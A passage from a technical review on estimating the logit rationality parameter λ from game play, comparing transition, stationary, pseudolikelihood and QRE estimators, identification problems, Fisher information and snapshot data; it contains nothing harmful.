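10/(1 + exp(−2λ)) + 5/(1 + exp(−λ)) = 11,

which gives λ = 0.619. Ten revisions cannot pin λ down: the record is 74% as likely at λ = 1 as at the estimate, and 36% as likely at λ = 0.

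This calculation doesn't use the stationary distribution, so play can start anywhere and the record can stop at any time. It therefore avoids the error described earlier for pairs that are slow to leave BB. If a pair with λ = 4 stays at BB for 55 revisions and leaves on the next one, the transition likelihood gives an estimate of log 55, or about 4.01, while the stationary likelihood gives 0.32.

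The same method works when players revise simultaneously. In each round, every player makes one choice in response to the previous round, and the total log-likelihood is the sum of the log-likelihoods of these choices.

### Revisions that change nothing

Four of the ten revisions in the table left the joint action unchanged. Many records would omit such revisions, because an outside observer sees only changes. If an analyst treated the six changes as the full record, the estimate of λ would fall from 0.619 to 0.13, because the chosen payoffs would total 5, barely above the 4.5 expected from random choice.

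A longer record would make this error worse. Under detailed balance, steps from AA to AB are as frequent in the long run as steps from AB to AA, so half the changes made by players who face A are switches to A and half are to B, whatever the value of λ. The same is true of players who face B, so the estimate tends to zero.

The analyst does not always need to know which player revised. In the example, every revision that changed nothing happened at AA or BB, where both players face the same choice probabilities, so a record of only the joint action after each step would give the same estimate of 0.619. The estimate does depend on how many times players reconsidered and kept the same action.

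This problem held back research on a harder task, learning from play who interacts with whom and how strongly. Gaitonde, Moitra and Mossel (2025), in *Better Models and Algorithms for Learning Ising Models from Dynamics*, note that all earlier methods for this task required a record of every revision, including those that left the player's action unchanged. (The Ising model is the physicists' name for a Gibbs distribution over the actions of players who have two actions each and interact in pairs.) In their example, people choose between two technologies. A platform might see that someone visited a product page without buying, but such information is usually expensive or unavailable.

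Their method is the first efficient one that needs only the changes and their timing. It looks for short sequences of changes by pairs of players. If each player interacts with at most a fixed number of others, the number of revisions it needs per player grows only logarithmically with the population. The interaction strengths it estimates are products of λ and the payoffs. *Learning Gaussian Graphical Models from a Glauber Trajectory Without Mixing* (2026) solves a similar problem for continuous variables without waiting for the process to mix, but reports that its constants are too large for practical use.

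### Joint actions without their order

If only joint actions are available, λ has to come from the stationary distribution. In a potential game with one-at-a-time revision, this is the Gibbs distribution, and T independent observations x₁, …, x_T have the log-likelihood

ℓ(λ) = λ Σ Φ(xₜ) − T log Z(λ), with Z(λ) = Σ exp(λΦ(z)),

where the first sum runs over the observations and the second over all joint actions z. The derivative of log Z is Σ Φ(z) exp(λΦ(z))/Z, which is the expected potential under the model. Setting the derivative of ℓ to zero therefore gives a simple condition: the average potential in the data must equal the model's expected potential. The second derivative is −T times the variance of the potential, so this likelihood is concave too.

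The previous section used 100 plays of the coordination game in which player 1 chose A 85 times and player 2 chose it 75 times. Suppose the joint actions were AA 70 times, AB 15 times, BA 5 times and BB 10 times. The average potential is (2 × 70 + 10)/100 = 1.5. With z = exp(λ), the expected potential is (2z² + z)/(z² + z + 2), which equals 1.5 at z = 3, so the estimate of λ is log 3, or about 1.10.

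Only the average potential affects the estimate of λ. If the players had chosen AA 75 times and mismatched 25 times, the estimate would still be 1.10. The rest of the data can be used to test the model. At λ = 1.10, the model predicts BB in 21% of plays, about twice the observed 10%, so the fit is poor even though the average potential matches exactly.

The estimate of λ also depends on how the analyst assumes players revise. Under simultaneous revision, each player's long-run odds of choosing A are (1 + exp(2λ))/(1 + exp(λ)). Players chose A in 80% of the 200 choices, so the estimated odds are 4 and the estimate of λ is 1.54. Logit QRE gave 0.99 for the same choices, so a λ fitted under one model can't be used in another.

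The observations need to be independent, or nearly so, which means they should come from different groups or from times far apart compared with the mixing time. They must also come from play that has reached its stationary distribution. The transition likelihood does not require independent observations or stationary play.

The matching condition extends to several unknown parameters. If λΦ(x) is a weighted sum of known statistics of the joint action x, the log-likelihood is concave in the weights, and at its maximum the sample average of each statistic equals its expectation under the model. *Discrete Games in Endogenous Networks* (2017) writes the stationary likelihood in this form for a game in which people choose both their friends and their behaviour.

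### Pseudolikelihood

Computing the stationary likelihood requires Z, a sum over all joint actions. With two actions each, two players have four joint actions, but 100 players have about 1.3 × 10³⁰. When every player interacts equally with every other, the analyst can group joint actions by the number of players who choose A, which leaves 101 terms, but most networks don't allow this grouping.

The statistician Julian Besag proposed a way round this in 1975. Instead of the probability of the whole joint action, the analyst multiplies together the probability of each player's action given everyone else's. In a potential game these conditional probabilities are the logit responses, so the pseudolikelihood of a joint action x is

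PL(λ) = Π exp(λuᵢ(x)) / Σ exp(λuᵢ(b, x₋ᵢ)),

where the product runs over players i and the sum over player i's actions b. For 100 players with two actions each, this takes 200 exponentials. It has the same form as the transition likelihood, as if every player had just revised and kept their current action. The logarithm is therefore concave, and the same regression software can maximise it.

Each of the 100 plays above supplies two choices. Players faced A 160 times and chose A in 140 of them. They faced B 40 times and chose B in 20. The pseudolikelihood estimate is 0.87, compared with 1.10 from the full likelihood. The two disagree because these data do not fit the Gibbs distribution well. If the data do come from a Gibbs distribution, both estimates approach the true value as the number of samples grows, as *Inverse Ising inference using all the data* (2011) shows for pseudolikelihood.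 *Learning the Inverse Temperature of Ising Models under Hard Constraints* (2025) uses pseudolikelihood to estimate λ from a single joint action of a large population in which some joint actions are forbidden.

Pseudolikelihood fails when the stationary distribution's conditional probabilities are not logit responses. If players of the coordination game revise simultaneously with λ = 1, their actions within a round are independent, and the pseudolikelihood estimate tends to 0.28 as the sample grows. In matching pennies with one-at-a-time revision and equal revision rates, the estimate tends to zero for every true λ because all four joint actions are equally likely.

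### One morning's train choices in Tokyo

In large populations, the analyst can also replace the sum, which has a very large number of terms, with a maximisation. As an earlier section showed for well-mixed populations, the stationary probability of a population state is roughly proportional to exp(λI·F), where I is the number of people and F is the average potential plus 1/λ times the entropy. The largest term dominates the normalising sum, so the log-likelihood per person is approximately λ times the difference between F at the observed state and the maximum of F.

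Fujishima and Matsumoto (2026), in *Estimating Rail Commuter Preferences under Endogenous Crowding*, apply this to a commuter line into central Tokyo. Each commuter picks a train, whose attractiveness depends on its travel time, how early or late it arrives, and how many others choose it. Because crowding depends only on the number of passengers, the game has a potential. Fujishima and Matsumoto treat the choices of 2,740 survey respondents, scaled up to 140,473 commuters at 27 stations, as one draw from the stationary distribution. More passengers make a train less attractive, which makes F strictly concave, so a program can find its maximum reliably. In a coordination game, F could have several peaks.

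The likelihood depends on each disutility only through its ratio to the noise level, 1/λ, so λ cancels out of the ratios between disutilities. In the main estimate, arriving a minute early is as bad as 0.39 extra minutes on the train, and arriving a minute late is as bad as 0.49. A minute in a train filled to its rated capacity is as bad as 1.04 minutes in an empty one. This last figure is fragile, because the estimated disutility of crowding fell to zero in three of four versions of the model when Fujishima and Matsumoto let preferred arrival times vary with people's working hours. The survey covers a single day, so it cannot show whether commuters' choices had settled.

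Economists who study how networks form have the same difficulty with Z, since 30 people can form 2⁴³⁵ different networks. *Approximate Variational Estimation for a Model of Network Formation* (2017) uses variational methods, which replace log Z with a bound from simpler distributions. The mean-field approximation described earlier is one such method. *Network Data* (2019) says this line of work has made important progress on estimation but that major problems remain unsolved.

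### A test on simulated traffic

Aguirre Salazar and colleagues use the stationary likelihood for two players who revise simultaneously. They assume that each player's payoff is a weighted sum of known features of the joint action, such as the risk of a collision. For given weights, λ₁ and λ₂, the closed-form marginals give the four joint probabilities. They estimate the weights and both λ values by maximising the likelihood of T independent joint actions.

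They compare it with two methods based on correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by disobeying. ICE is an existing method that searches for payoffs that make the observed frequencies an approximate correlated equilibrium. CE-ML is their own maximum-likelihood version.

The first of the four experiments uses a game of chicken in which each player goes or waits. The payoff weights are 0.3 and 0.7 for player 1 and 0.4 and 0.6 for player 2. The data come from the correlated equilibrium with the highest entropy. The table gives the average absolute error in the four weights.

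| Observations | Fitted λ₁, λ₂ | Error, logit dynamics | Error, CE-ML | Error, ICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.155 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| 1,000 | 2, 2 | 0.433 | 0.114 | 0.133 |
| 2,000 | 0.5, 1 | 0.131 | 0.084 | 0.126 |

Setting every weight to 0.5, regardless of the data, would give an average error of 0.15. The logit estimator's error is slightly larger than this with 500 observations, much larger with 1,000, and slightly smaller with 2,000. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues attribute the jump at 1,000 to the higher fitted λ, which makes predicted play less random and the estimates more sensitive to sampling noise.

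Another possible explanation is the payoff scale. The published optimisation problem requires only that λ₁ and λ₂ are not negative. Multiplying λ₁ by four and dividing player 1's weights by four leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged but greatly changes the error in the weights. Unless the program also restricted the weights, the error of 0.433 may be a poor measure of how well the model fits.

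In the second experiment, two cars approach a junction without signals. Each driver now has eight weights, on features such as urgency and the risk of a near-collision, and the data again come from the correlated equilibrium with the highest entropy. The logit estimator's average errors are 0.041, 0.040 and 0.043 for 500, 1,000 and 2,000 observations, compared with 0.017 to 0.019 for CE-ML and 0.111 for ICE. Quadrupling the data does not reduce the logit estimator's error, which is consistent with the error coming mainly from a wrong model rather than too few observations.

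Both fitted λ values are exactly 3 at all three sample sizes. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues conclude that the drivers behave almost deterministically. However, every λ they report is a multiple of 0.5 and none exceeds 3, which suggests that the program searched a coarse grid ending at 3. If so, 3 may only be the largest value it could return.

In the third experiment, a mediator recommends actions and the drivers follow them. With 500 observations, CE-ML predicts 86.4% of actions correctly and ICE predicts 41.8%. The paper reports no result for the logit estimator.

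The fourth experiment comes closest to the situation the logit model describes. Drivers in the traffic simulator SUMO act without coordination, again for 500 observations. The logit estimator predicts 72.6% of actions correctly, whether λ₁ and λ₂ are fixed at 1 or fitted by the program, which gives λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 3. The paper doesn't report accuracy here for the other two methods or for a simple rule such as always predicting the more common action, so it is hard to tell whether 72.6% is good.

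Aguirre Salazar and colleagues report that fitting the λ values brings the model closer to the observed joint frequencies, and they take this as evidence that the two drivers differ in rationality. But if the weights are free, a model with λ₂ = 3 makes the same predictions as one with λ₂ = 1 and weights three times as large. The two versions are therefore the same model, and any difference in fit must come from the search procedure or an unstated restriction on the weights.

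None of the four experiments draws data from logit dynamics with a known λ. They usefully test how the estimator performs on play from other sources, but not whether it can recover λ when its assumptions hold. Testing that would require simulating play with a known λ, as Bland and Turocy did for QRE.

### Counting the unknowns

Such a test would fail in the chicken experiment. Two players who revise simultaneously act independently within a round, so the stationary distribution contains only two numbers, the frequency with which each player goes. The estimator has six unknowns, two λ values and four weights, so many combinations of them fit equally well.

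The coordination game has the same problem if its payoffs are unknown. Under simultaneous revision at λ = 1, the usual payoffs of 2 for matching on A and 1 for matching on B give the same frequency of A as payoffs of 1.26 and 0, or 3.84 and 3. *Joint estimation of parameters in Ising model* (2018) discusses a similar case, in which an analyst sees one joint action of a population where everyone interacts equally with everyone else. In that case, the maximum-likelihood estimate of interaction strength and bias together does not exist, although the analyst can estimate either one if the other is known.

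Payoffs that vary across encounters can help. In the traffic game, each pair of cars arrives with its own speeds and distances, so the same weights produce a different payoff table and different predicted frequencies in each encounter. Enough variety can determine the product of λ and the weights for each driver. Separating λ from the weights still requires either a convention, such as weights that add up to one, or a feature whose payoff the analyst already knows.

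However, this variety violates an assumption behind the stationary distribution, which is that the same two drivers respond to each other repeatedly with the same payoff table. In the simulator, each driver makes one decision per encounter, and the next encounter has different payoffs.

### Learning rewards from demonstrations

Seven years earlier, Yu and colleagues had fitted a stationary distribution of logit responses to behaviour in much larger games. They used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate the agents' rewards from that behaviour, and set λ to 1, which fixes the scale of the rewards.

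The stationary distribution in their model has no closed form, so they replaced the joint likelihood with Besag's pseudolikelihood. They state that as the number of independent demonstrations grows, the pseudolikelihood has a stationary point that tends to the maximiser of the joint likelihood. The proof compares each action's probability in the stationary distribution, given the others' actions, with its logit response probability. It takes the two to be equal at the true rewards, so the derivative is zero there.

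In potential games, the stationary probability of a player's action given the others' current actions equals the player's logit response probability, but this is not true in general. Suppose two players take turns in matching pennies, where player 1 wants the coins to match and player 2 wants them to differ. If the analyst records play just after player 2 moves, the coins will rarely match. Pseudolikelihood treats player 1's action as a response to the coin that player 2 has just shown, so with enough data the analyst would wrongly conclude that player 1 wants the coins to differ.

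Even the logit responses are hard to compute when agents act over many periods in a continuous space. Yu and colleagues therefore train two sets of programs against each other. One set learns to distinguish demonstrations from imitations, using a formula that contains an estimate of the reward, and the other learns to produce better imitations. They tested the method on three simulated tasks with 200 demonstrations of 50 steps each. In a competitive task, where one agent tries to reach a target and another tries to keep it away, the average correlation between learned and true rewards was 0.69, compared with 0.45 for an earlier method. This is encouraging because the theorem does not cover that task. But a standard algorithm trained the demonstrators on the true rewards, and a correlation ignores scale, so these results do not test λ either.

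Bergerson (2021), in the review *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, counts this stationary distribution among the more promising alternatives to Nash equilibrium for modelling imperfect human play. An and Du (2026) later returned to recorded sequences in *DIML*, which infers a hidden payoff rule, such as a platform's fees, from the order in which agents act. In their model, each agent keeps a running average of what every action would have earned and chooses by the logit rule. If the average gives all its weight to the latest round, the model is logit best-response dynamics with simultaneous revision, and the method maximises the transition likelihood.

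An and Du test their method on simulated agents whose payoffs and learning rules they know. It recovers payoff differences well in games with three or four agents and in games with up to 300. When they give it the wrong learning rule, for example a wrong λ, it predicts behaviour under new conditions much less accurately. In these tests they supply λ to recover payoffs, whereas an analyst estimating λ has to supply the payoffs.

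With human players, nobody knows the true λ, but the experimenter knows the payoffs. In *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics*, Noti (2021) uses the known payoffs to test several models on 2x2 games that people played for 200 rounds. She hides one payoff at a time, estimates it from the choices, and compares the estimate with the true value. Logit QRE and three other behavioural models gave more accurate estimates than Nash equilibrium. For QRE she used λ = 1.05, the value that best fitted the same experiments when all the payoffs were known, so the QRE estimates were not entirely independent of the hidden payoffs. Nobody has yet tested the stationary distribution of logit dynamics in a comparable way.

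## What the data can identify and how many observations are needed

A maximum-likelihood program returns some value of λ for almost any dataset, but the value means little unless other values of λ would have produced noticeably different data. In some games, changing λ does not noticeably change the data, no matter how many observations are collected. In other games λ does affect play, but an experiment of ordinary size gives only a rough estimate of it.

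### Unknown payoffs

Choices identify only the product of λ and the payoff scale, so an analyst who knows neither has to fix one of them. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, assume that payoffs are weighted sums of known features and fix the scale by assuming a length for the vector of weights. If the true length is 5 and the analyst assumes 1, the estimate of λ is five times the true value, but the relative sizes of the weights are still right.

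Fixing the scale may not be enough to identify the payoffs. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) notes that many payoff functions can explain the same Nash equilibrium, even if the analyst observes it exactly. Logit noise helps because the frequency of a mistake shows how much payoff the player loses by making it. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) works out when this is enough to identify the payoffs in two-player zero-sum games.

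Let Q(a, b) be player 1's payoff, and let μ and ν be the two players' QRE strategies. Taking logarithms of the QRE conditions and comparing each action with action 1 gives

λ Σ ν(b)(Q(a, b) − Q(1, b)) = log(μ(a)/μ(1))

λ Σ μ(a)(Q(a, 1) − Q(a, b)) = log(ν(b)/ν(1)),

where the first sum runs over b and the second over a. If the players have m and n actions, there are m + n − 2 equations for mn payoffs. A 3x3 game has nine payoffs and only four equations. Liao and colleagues therefore also assume that payoffs are weighted sums of d known features. For known λ and known frequencies, the equations are linear in the d weights. They have a unique solution if and only if their coefficient matrix has rank d, which means that every change in the weights would change at least one predicted log-odds. This requires d to be at most m + n − 2.

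For example, take a version of matching pennies in which player 1 wins g from player 2 if both show heads, k if both show tails, and nothing otherwise. With λ = 1, and with μ and ν now standing for the probabilities of heads, the equations are

νg − (1 − ν)k = log(μ/(1 − μ))

−μg + (1 − μ)k = log(ν/(1 − ν)).

The determinant of the coefficient matrix is ν − μ, so the rank condition fails only when the two players show heads equally often, which happens when g = k. Both players then choose uniformly, and every common value of g and k fits. If g = 2 and k = 1, player 1 shows heads 52.2% of the time and player 2 36.2%, and the equations recover both payoffs.

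Recovering the payoffs from a sample is harder. With frequencies from 100 plays, the standard error of g is about 1.3, and reducing it to 0.1 takes about 16,000 plays. The two equations are nearly parallel, so small sampling errors in the frequencies change the solution a lot. Liao and colleagues prove that the error in the payoffs shrinks at a rate of one over the square root of the number of plays, but the constants multiplying that rate can be very large when the rank condition only just holds.

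Virk and colleagues prove that when λ is also unknown, λ and a normalised set of weights are jointly identifiable if and only if the rank condition holds and play is not uniform. The second requirement is redundant because if the matrix has full rank and the weights are not all zero, some log-odds must differ from zero, so play cannot be uniform.

If the rank condition fails, an analyst can still report the set of all weight vectors that nearly satisfy the equations. Liao and colleagues prove that, with a suitable tolerance and a bound on the size of the weights, this set converges to the set of all weight vectors that fit the true frequencies.

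### Games where frequencies reveal nothing about λ

Even with known payoffs, choice frequencies may not identify λ. If uniform play is a logit QRE at one positive λ, it is a QRE at every λ, as Bland and Turocy note, because all of a player's actions must then have the same expected payoff. In matching pennies, uniform play is the only QRE at each λ, so even a million plays would fit λ = 0.1 and λ = 10 equally well.

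The empirical payoff approach still gives an estimate, but it is always zero. When payoffs are calculated against the observed frequencies, one player loses whatever the other gains over random choice, so their combined payoff never exceeds the combined payoff from random choice.

If players revise one at a time, the order of moves solves the problem. At λ = 1, a revising player picks the winning side 88% of the time, and 100 recorded revisions give a standard error of about 0.15 for the estimate of λ. This works only if players respond to the actions they have just seen.

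### Fitting the wrong model

Suppose players of the coordination game revise one at a time with λ = 1, and an analyst fits logit QRE to their joint actions. They choose A 69.3% of the time, and QRE matches this frequency at

λ = log(0.693/0.307)/(3 × 0.693 − 1) = 0.754.

When the true λ is 1, a larger sample makes the estimate more precise but does not bring it closer to 1. With 10,000 independent observations, the analyst would report 0.754 with a standard error of 0.007. The table shows the value each estimate converges to for the same true λ.

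| Play comes from | QRE fit | One-at-a-time fit | Simultaneous fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit QRE | 1 | 0.815 | 1.560 |
| One-at-a-time revision | 0.754 | 1 | 1 |
| Simultaneous revision | 0.754 | 0.420 | 1 |

An analyst who assumes simultaneous revision when players actually revise one at a time still gets the right λ, because the simultaneous-revision likelihood uses only how often each player chooses A, and that frequency is the same under both rules. Assuming one-at-a-time revision when players actually revise simultaneously gives an estimate of 0.420, because frequent mismatches imply noisy choices under the Gibbs distribution.

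The joint frequencies show that QRE fits data from one-at-a-time play poorly. The fitted QRE, with λ = 0.754, predicts that players match in 57 of 100 independent plays, with a standard deviation of 5, but they match in about 83. It gets the frequency of A right but predicts BB 9% of the time instead of 22%.

Under simultaneous revision, the joint frequencies exactly match those of a QRE with λ = 0.754, so the error is detectable only from the order of play. Players choose A 88% of the time after seeing A and 27% of the time after seeing B, while QRE predicts 69% in both cases. Twenty rounds would usually be enough to detect the difference.

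An experimenter who has only average frequencies can change the payoffs. If every payoff doubles and players still revise with λ = 1, the QRE estimate falls from 0.754 to 0.589. An experimenter who ignores the dynamics might conclude that people choose less carefully when stakes are higher.

In *Non-Strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)*, Chui, Hartline and Wright (2023) looked for this kind of error in human play. People played 3x3 games once each and saw only the payoffs. The researchers then split each payoff into units of a good and a sum of money, treated the value of a unit as unknown, and estimated it from the choices. Nash equilibrium gave the least accurate estimates, and QRE was also less accurate than models in which some players follow simple rules without predicting what the other player will do. The wrong model distorted the estimated payoffs as well as the description of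 behaviour.

### Fisher information

If the model is right, the standard error of the maximum-likelihood estimate of λ from n independent observations is approximately 1/√(n·I(λ)), where I(λ) is the Fisher information in one observation. Fisher information is the expected curvature of the log-likelihood, which equals the variance of the log-likelihood's derivative.

For QRE, one play of the coordination game contains two independent choices, each A with probability p. The information is therefore 2(p′)²/(p(1 − p)), where p′ is the rate at which p changes with λ. Let w = p(1 − p). Differentiating log(p/(1 − p)) = λ(3p − 1) gives

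p′ = w(3p − 1)/(1 − 3λw),

so the information is

2w(3p − 1)²/(1 − 3λw)².

At λ = 1, p = 0.804 and w = 0.157, which gives 2.26.

For the Gibbs distribution, the information is the variance of the potential. At λ = 1, the average potential is 1.445 and the average of its square is 2.666, so the variance is 2.666 − 1.445² = 0.58.

Under simultaneous revision, a joint action again contains two independent choices. The log-odds of A rise with λ at the rate

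2exp(2λ)/(1 + exp(2λ)) − exp(λ)/(1 + exp(λ)),

which is 1.031 at λ = 1. The information is 2x(1 − x) times the square of this rate, where x = 0.693 is the frequency of A. The result is 0.45.

The Fisher information about λ from one recorded revision equals the variance of the reviser's payoff under the logit rule. At λ = 1, this variance is 0.420 when the opponent plays A and 0.197 when the opponent plays B. The average, weighted by how often players face each action, is 0.35.

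| λ | One play, QRE | One joint action, Gibbs | One joint action, simultaneous | One recorded revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 2.26 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.075 |
| 4 | 0.0027 | 0.020 | 0.037 | 0.0016 |

At λ = 1, 100 independent joint observations give a standard error of 0.067 for QRE, 0.132 for the Gibbs distribution and 0.149 for simultaneous revision, while 100 recorded revisions give 0.169. Reaching a standard error of 0.1 takes about 45 joint observations under QRE, 174 from the Gibbs distribution or 222 from simultaneous revision, or about 285 recorded revisions.

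QRE looks so informative at λ = 1 because of feedback between the players. A higher λ makes each player choose A more often, which makes A more attractive to the other. Without this feedback, the information would be only the numerator of the formula, 0.63. The small standard error therefore depends heavily on the assumption that players are in equilibrium.

The empirical payoff approach is equally precise in this game when the sample is large. However, a program that treats the computed payoffs as fixed overstates the standard error, reporting 0.126 for 100 plays when the true value is 0.067. Resampling the plays and recomputing the payoffs for each resample avoids this error.

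### Why estimates become infinite

When λ is large, mistakes are too rare to measure. A player with λ = 4 who faces A chooses B about once in 2,980 revisions, so 100 revisions against A contain no mistake with probability 0.967. The estimate of λ is infinite whenever the sample contains no mistake, which still happens in 16% of such samples at λ = 2. An infinite estimate from 100 revisions is therefore weak evidence that a player never makes mistakes.

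Statisticians call this problem separation. It occurs when some combination of the explanatory variables perfectly predicts at least part of the data. In a record of revisions where λ is the only unknown, this happens when every choice is a best response to what the player saw. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) stresses that separation indicates a diverging coefficient and is not evidence that the true probability is exactly one.

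Software that reports a large finite number instead can also give a misleading standard error. *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* (Rusch, Sablica and Hornik, 2026) gives an example from a survey about trips to a lake in Texas. Everyone who had paid the lake's annual fee had visited. A standard logit program estimated the coefficient on paying the fee as 15.98, with a standard error of 602.9 and a p-value of 0.98. An analyst could easily conclude that the fee was irrelevant and drop it from the model, although paying it predicted a visit perfectly.

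The usual test, which divides an estimate by its standard error, can mislead even when the estimate is finite. Suppose a player faces A 100 times and makes 10 mistakes. The estimate of λ is 1.10, which is 6.6 standard errors above zero. With only one mistake, the estimate rises to 2.30 but is just 4.6 standard errors above zero. The test statistic falls even though the evidence against random choice is stronger, because the standard error grows faster than the estimate. This is the Hauck–Donner effect, which *On the Hauck-Donner Effect in Wald Tests* (Yee, 2020) characterises for many regression models. Here it occurs when the mistake rate is below about 8%. A likelihood-ratio test instead uses twice the difference between the log-likelihood at the estimate and that at λ = 0. This statistic rises with the strength of the evidence, from 74 with ten mistakes to 127 with one.

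### Intervals, priors and smaller payoff gaps

The usual 95% likelihood interval contains every λ whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. For 100 revisions against A with no mistakes, the log-likelihood is −100 log(1 + exp(−2λ)), and the interval runs from 1.97 to infinity. The cut-off is only approximate when the estimate is infinite. An exact calculation gives a lower limit of 1.75, the value at which a record with no mistakes has a probability of 5%. Both intervals show that the data rule out small values of λ but barely distinguish between large ones.

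Analysts should check intervals that software computes automatically. In the lake example, the program gave a lower limit of −25.6 for the fee coefficient and no upper limit. The lower limit can't be right, because with a coefficient that low, the people who paid the fee and visited would almost certainly have stayed away.

A prior or a penalty keeps the estimate finite. One common choice, due to David Firth, adds half the logarithm of the Fisher information to the log-likelihood. For a player who always faces A, this amounts to adding half a correct choice and half a mistake to the data. With no mistakes in 100 revisions, the odds of A become 100.5 to 0.5, and the estimate is log(201)/2, or 2.65. *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (Kosmidis and Firth, 2018) proves that this kind of penalty always gives finite estimates in logit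 regressions without redundant explanatory variables, and that it pulls the fitted probabilities towards one half.

The finite estimate has a drawback that Kosmidis and Firth think users have largely overlooked. In the example, 2.65 is the highest estimate that 100 revisions can produce, and adding 1.96 standard errors gives 4.05, so a 95% interval of this form will never contain a true λ of 5. A Bayesian prior has a similar effect. A record with no mistakes is 78% as likely at λ = 3 as at infinite λ, so the prior largely determines how much weight the higher values receive.

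Changing the payoffs in the experiment can improve the estimate of λ more than changing the statistical method. If two actions differ in payoff by d, the information about λ from one choice between them is d² times the product of the two choice probabilities. This is highest when d is about 2.4/λ, where the player chooses the worse action 8.3% of the time. For a player with λ = 4, a gap of 0.6 gives about 20 times as much information per choice as the gap of 2 that the player faces against A.

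One choice between two actions provides at most 0.44/λ² of Fisher information about λ, even at the best payoff gap. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of λ therefore requires at least 228 recorded choices. The best gap depends on λ, which the experimenter does not know in advance, so using several different gaps is safer than using one. Pooling the choices across gaps assumes that λ stays the same when payoffs change.

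### Dependent observations

The standard errors for joint actions above assume independent observations. Consecutive joint actions are not independent, because one revision changes at most one player's action. If r₁, r₂, … are the correlations between values of a statistic that are one step apart, two steps apart and so on, then T consecutive observations estimate its long-run average about as precisely as

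T/(1 + 2(r₁ + r₂ + …))

independent ones. This number is the effective sample size.

Suppose an analyst records the joint action after each of 1,000 revisions at λ = 1 and uses the stationary likelihood. The correlation between the potential after one revision and after the next is 0.39, and it is multiplied by 0.81 for each further revision between them. Dividing 1,000 by the resulting denominator, about 5, gives an effective sample size of 199. The true standard error of λ is 0.093, but a program that assumes independence would report 0.042.

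The transition likelihood does not require independent observations and gives a more precise estimate from the same record, with a standard error of 0.053 at λ = 1. At that value, a single joint action provides more information than a single revision (0.58 against 0.35), but only if the observations are far enough apart in time to be independent.

### One snapshot of a large population

Sometimes the only data are the actions of many people at one moment. Whether this is enough to estimate λ depends on how their payoffs are connected.

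Chatterjee's *Estimation in spin glasses* (2007) studies a Gibbs distribution for N players with two actions each, where the analyst knows who interacts with whom and only the overall interaction strength λ is unknown. If the total influence on players stays bounded in a suitable sense, and interaction changes log Z by an amount proportional to N, the error of the pseudolikelihood estimate from a single snapshot shrinks like 1/√N. Adding players to the snapshot therefore reduces the error at the same rate as adding independent observations, although the constants may be worse.

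The second condition can fail in a simple game. Suppose each person chooses A or B and plays everyone else, earning 1 from each person who made the same choice and 0 from the others, and their payoff is the average of these earnings. Below λ = 2, the population stays close to an even split. In a population of 10,000, the number choosing A is about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50 at λ = 0 and 71 at λ = 1. The snapshot contains only one draw of this number, and a count of 5,060 would be unsurprising at either value of λ. A larger population doesn't help, since it still provides only one draw.

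In Chatterjee's calculation for this game, the pseudolikelihood estimate tends to 2 for every true λ below 2. The calculation includes each player's own action in the average that player responds to. If players respond only to others, the estimate does not converge to a single value. At λ = 1, it is zero in about 52% of large populations and between 0 and 2 in the rest.

No other estimator does better. Bhattacharya and Mukherjee (2015) prove in *Inference in Ising Models* that no estimator converges to the true λ if log Z, measured relative to random choice, stays bounded as the population grows. Even a test between two given values of λ in this range has an error probability that does not go to zero. Above λ = 2, a clear majority of the population chooses one action, and we can estimate λ from the size of that majority with an error of order 1/√N.

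The impossibility result depends on the symmetry between A and B. In the running coordination game, A has the higher payoff, so the share of people who choose it changes with λ. If everyone plays with everyone else at λ = 1, a snapshot of 10,000 people gives an estimate of λ with a standard error of about 0.013.

The estimate's error also depends on how many neighbours each person interacts with. If everyone has k neighbours and payoffs are averages over them, Bhattacharya and Mukherjee show that the error below λ = 2 is of order √(k/N). With 10,000 people and 100 neighbours each, the snapshot is therefore comparable to about 100 observations. Mukherjee, Bhowal and colleagues (2026), in *Ising Models on Inhomogeneous Random Graphs*, add confidence intervals for random networks in which only a small fraction of possible links exist. They give a simple formula for the estimate and prove that,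 in large networks, no other method has a smaller worst-case error near the true value. The error is of the order of the square root of the fraction of links that exist, so adding people improves the estimate only if that fraction falls.

Chatterjee doubted that his proof would extend to a second unknown parameter, such as a general preference for one action. *Joint parameter estimations for spin glasses* (Chen, Sen and Wu, 2024) proved that pseudolikelihood can estimate both parameters with errors of order 1/√N in models where some pairs prefer to match and others prefer to differ. This variety matters because it gives people in different positions different incentives within the same snapshot.

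Rules that forbid some joint actions reduce the information in a snapshot, because a player's action tells us nothing about λ if the rules allowed no other action given what the other players did. *Learning the Inverse Temperature of Ising Models under Hard Constraints* proves that, under its conditions, many players could still have changed their own actions without breaking a rule while the others' actions stayed fixed.

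### Learning from trajectories

A long enough record over time can be used to estimate λ even when a single snapshot cannot, because the population's state provides a new draw whenever it has had time to change. In the symmetric game where everyone plays with everyone else, the incentive to follow the majority is tiny at λ = 1, so each revision carries little information about λ, roughly 1/(2N). A standard error of 0.1 therefore takes about 200 recorded revisions per person, or two million for a population of 10,000.

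When λ is large, trajectories are also more realistic data than independent draws. Gaitonde and colleagues cite results that, if widely believed conjectures in computer science are true, there are networks with strong interactions for which no efficient process can produce independent draws from the Gibbs distribution. People revising their actions could not then produce such draws in a reasonable time either. The time that Gaitonde and colleagues' method needs grows exponentially with the largest total influence on any one person, which increases with λ. Some exponential growth of this kind is unavoidable because, when people almost always respond in the same way, the information comes from the rare exceptions. This is also why 100 revisions against A provide so little information at λ = 4.

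Predicting outcomes in such a population may be easier than estimating its parameters. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) studies a learner who observes a single trajectory of one-at-a-time logit revisions and tries to predict an outcome that depends on the current joint action. The learner can succeed even when the parameters are hard to estimate, provided that the rule linking joint actions to outcomes is simple enough and the learner sees who revised at each step, including revisions that changed nothing.

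## Whether one rationality parameter describes real players

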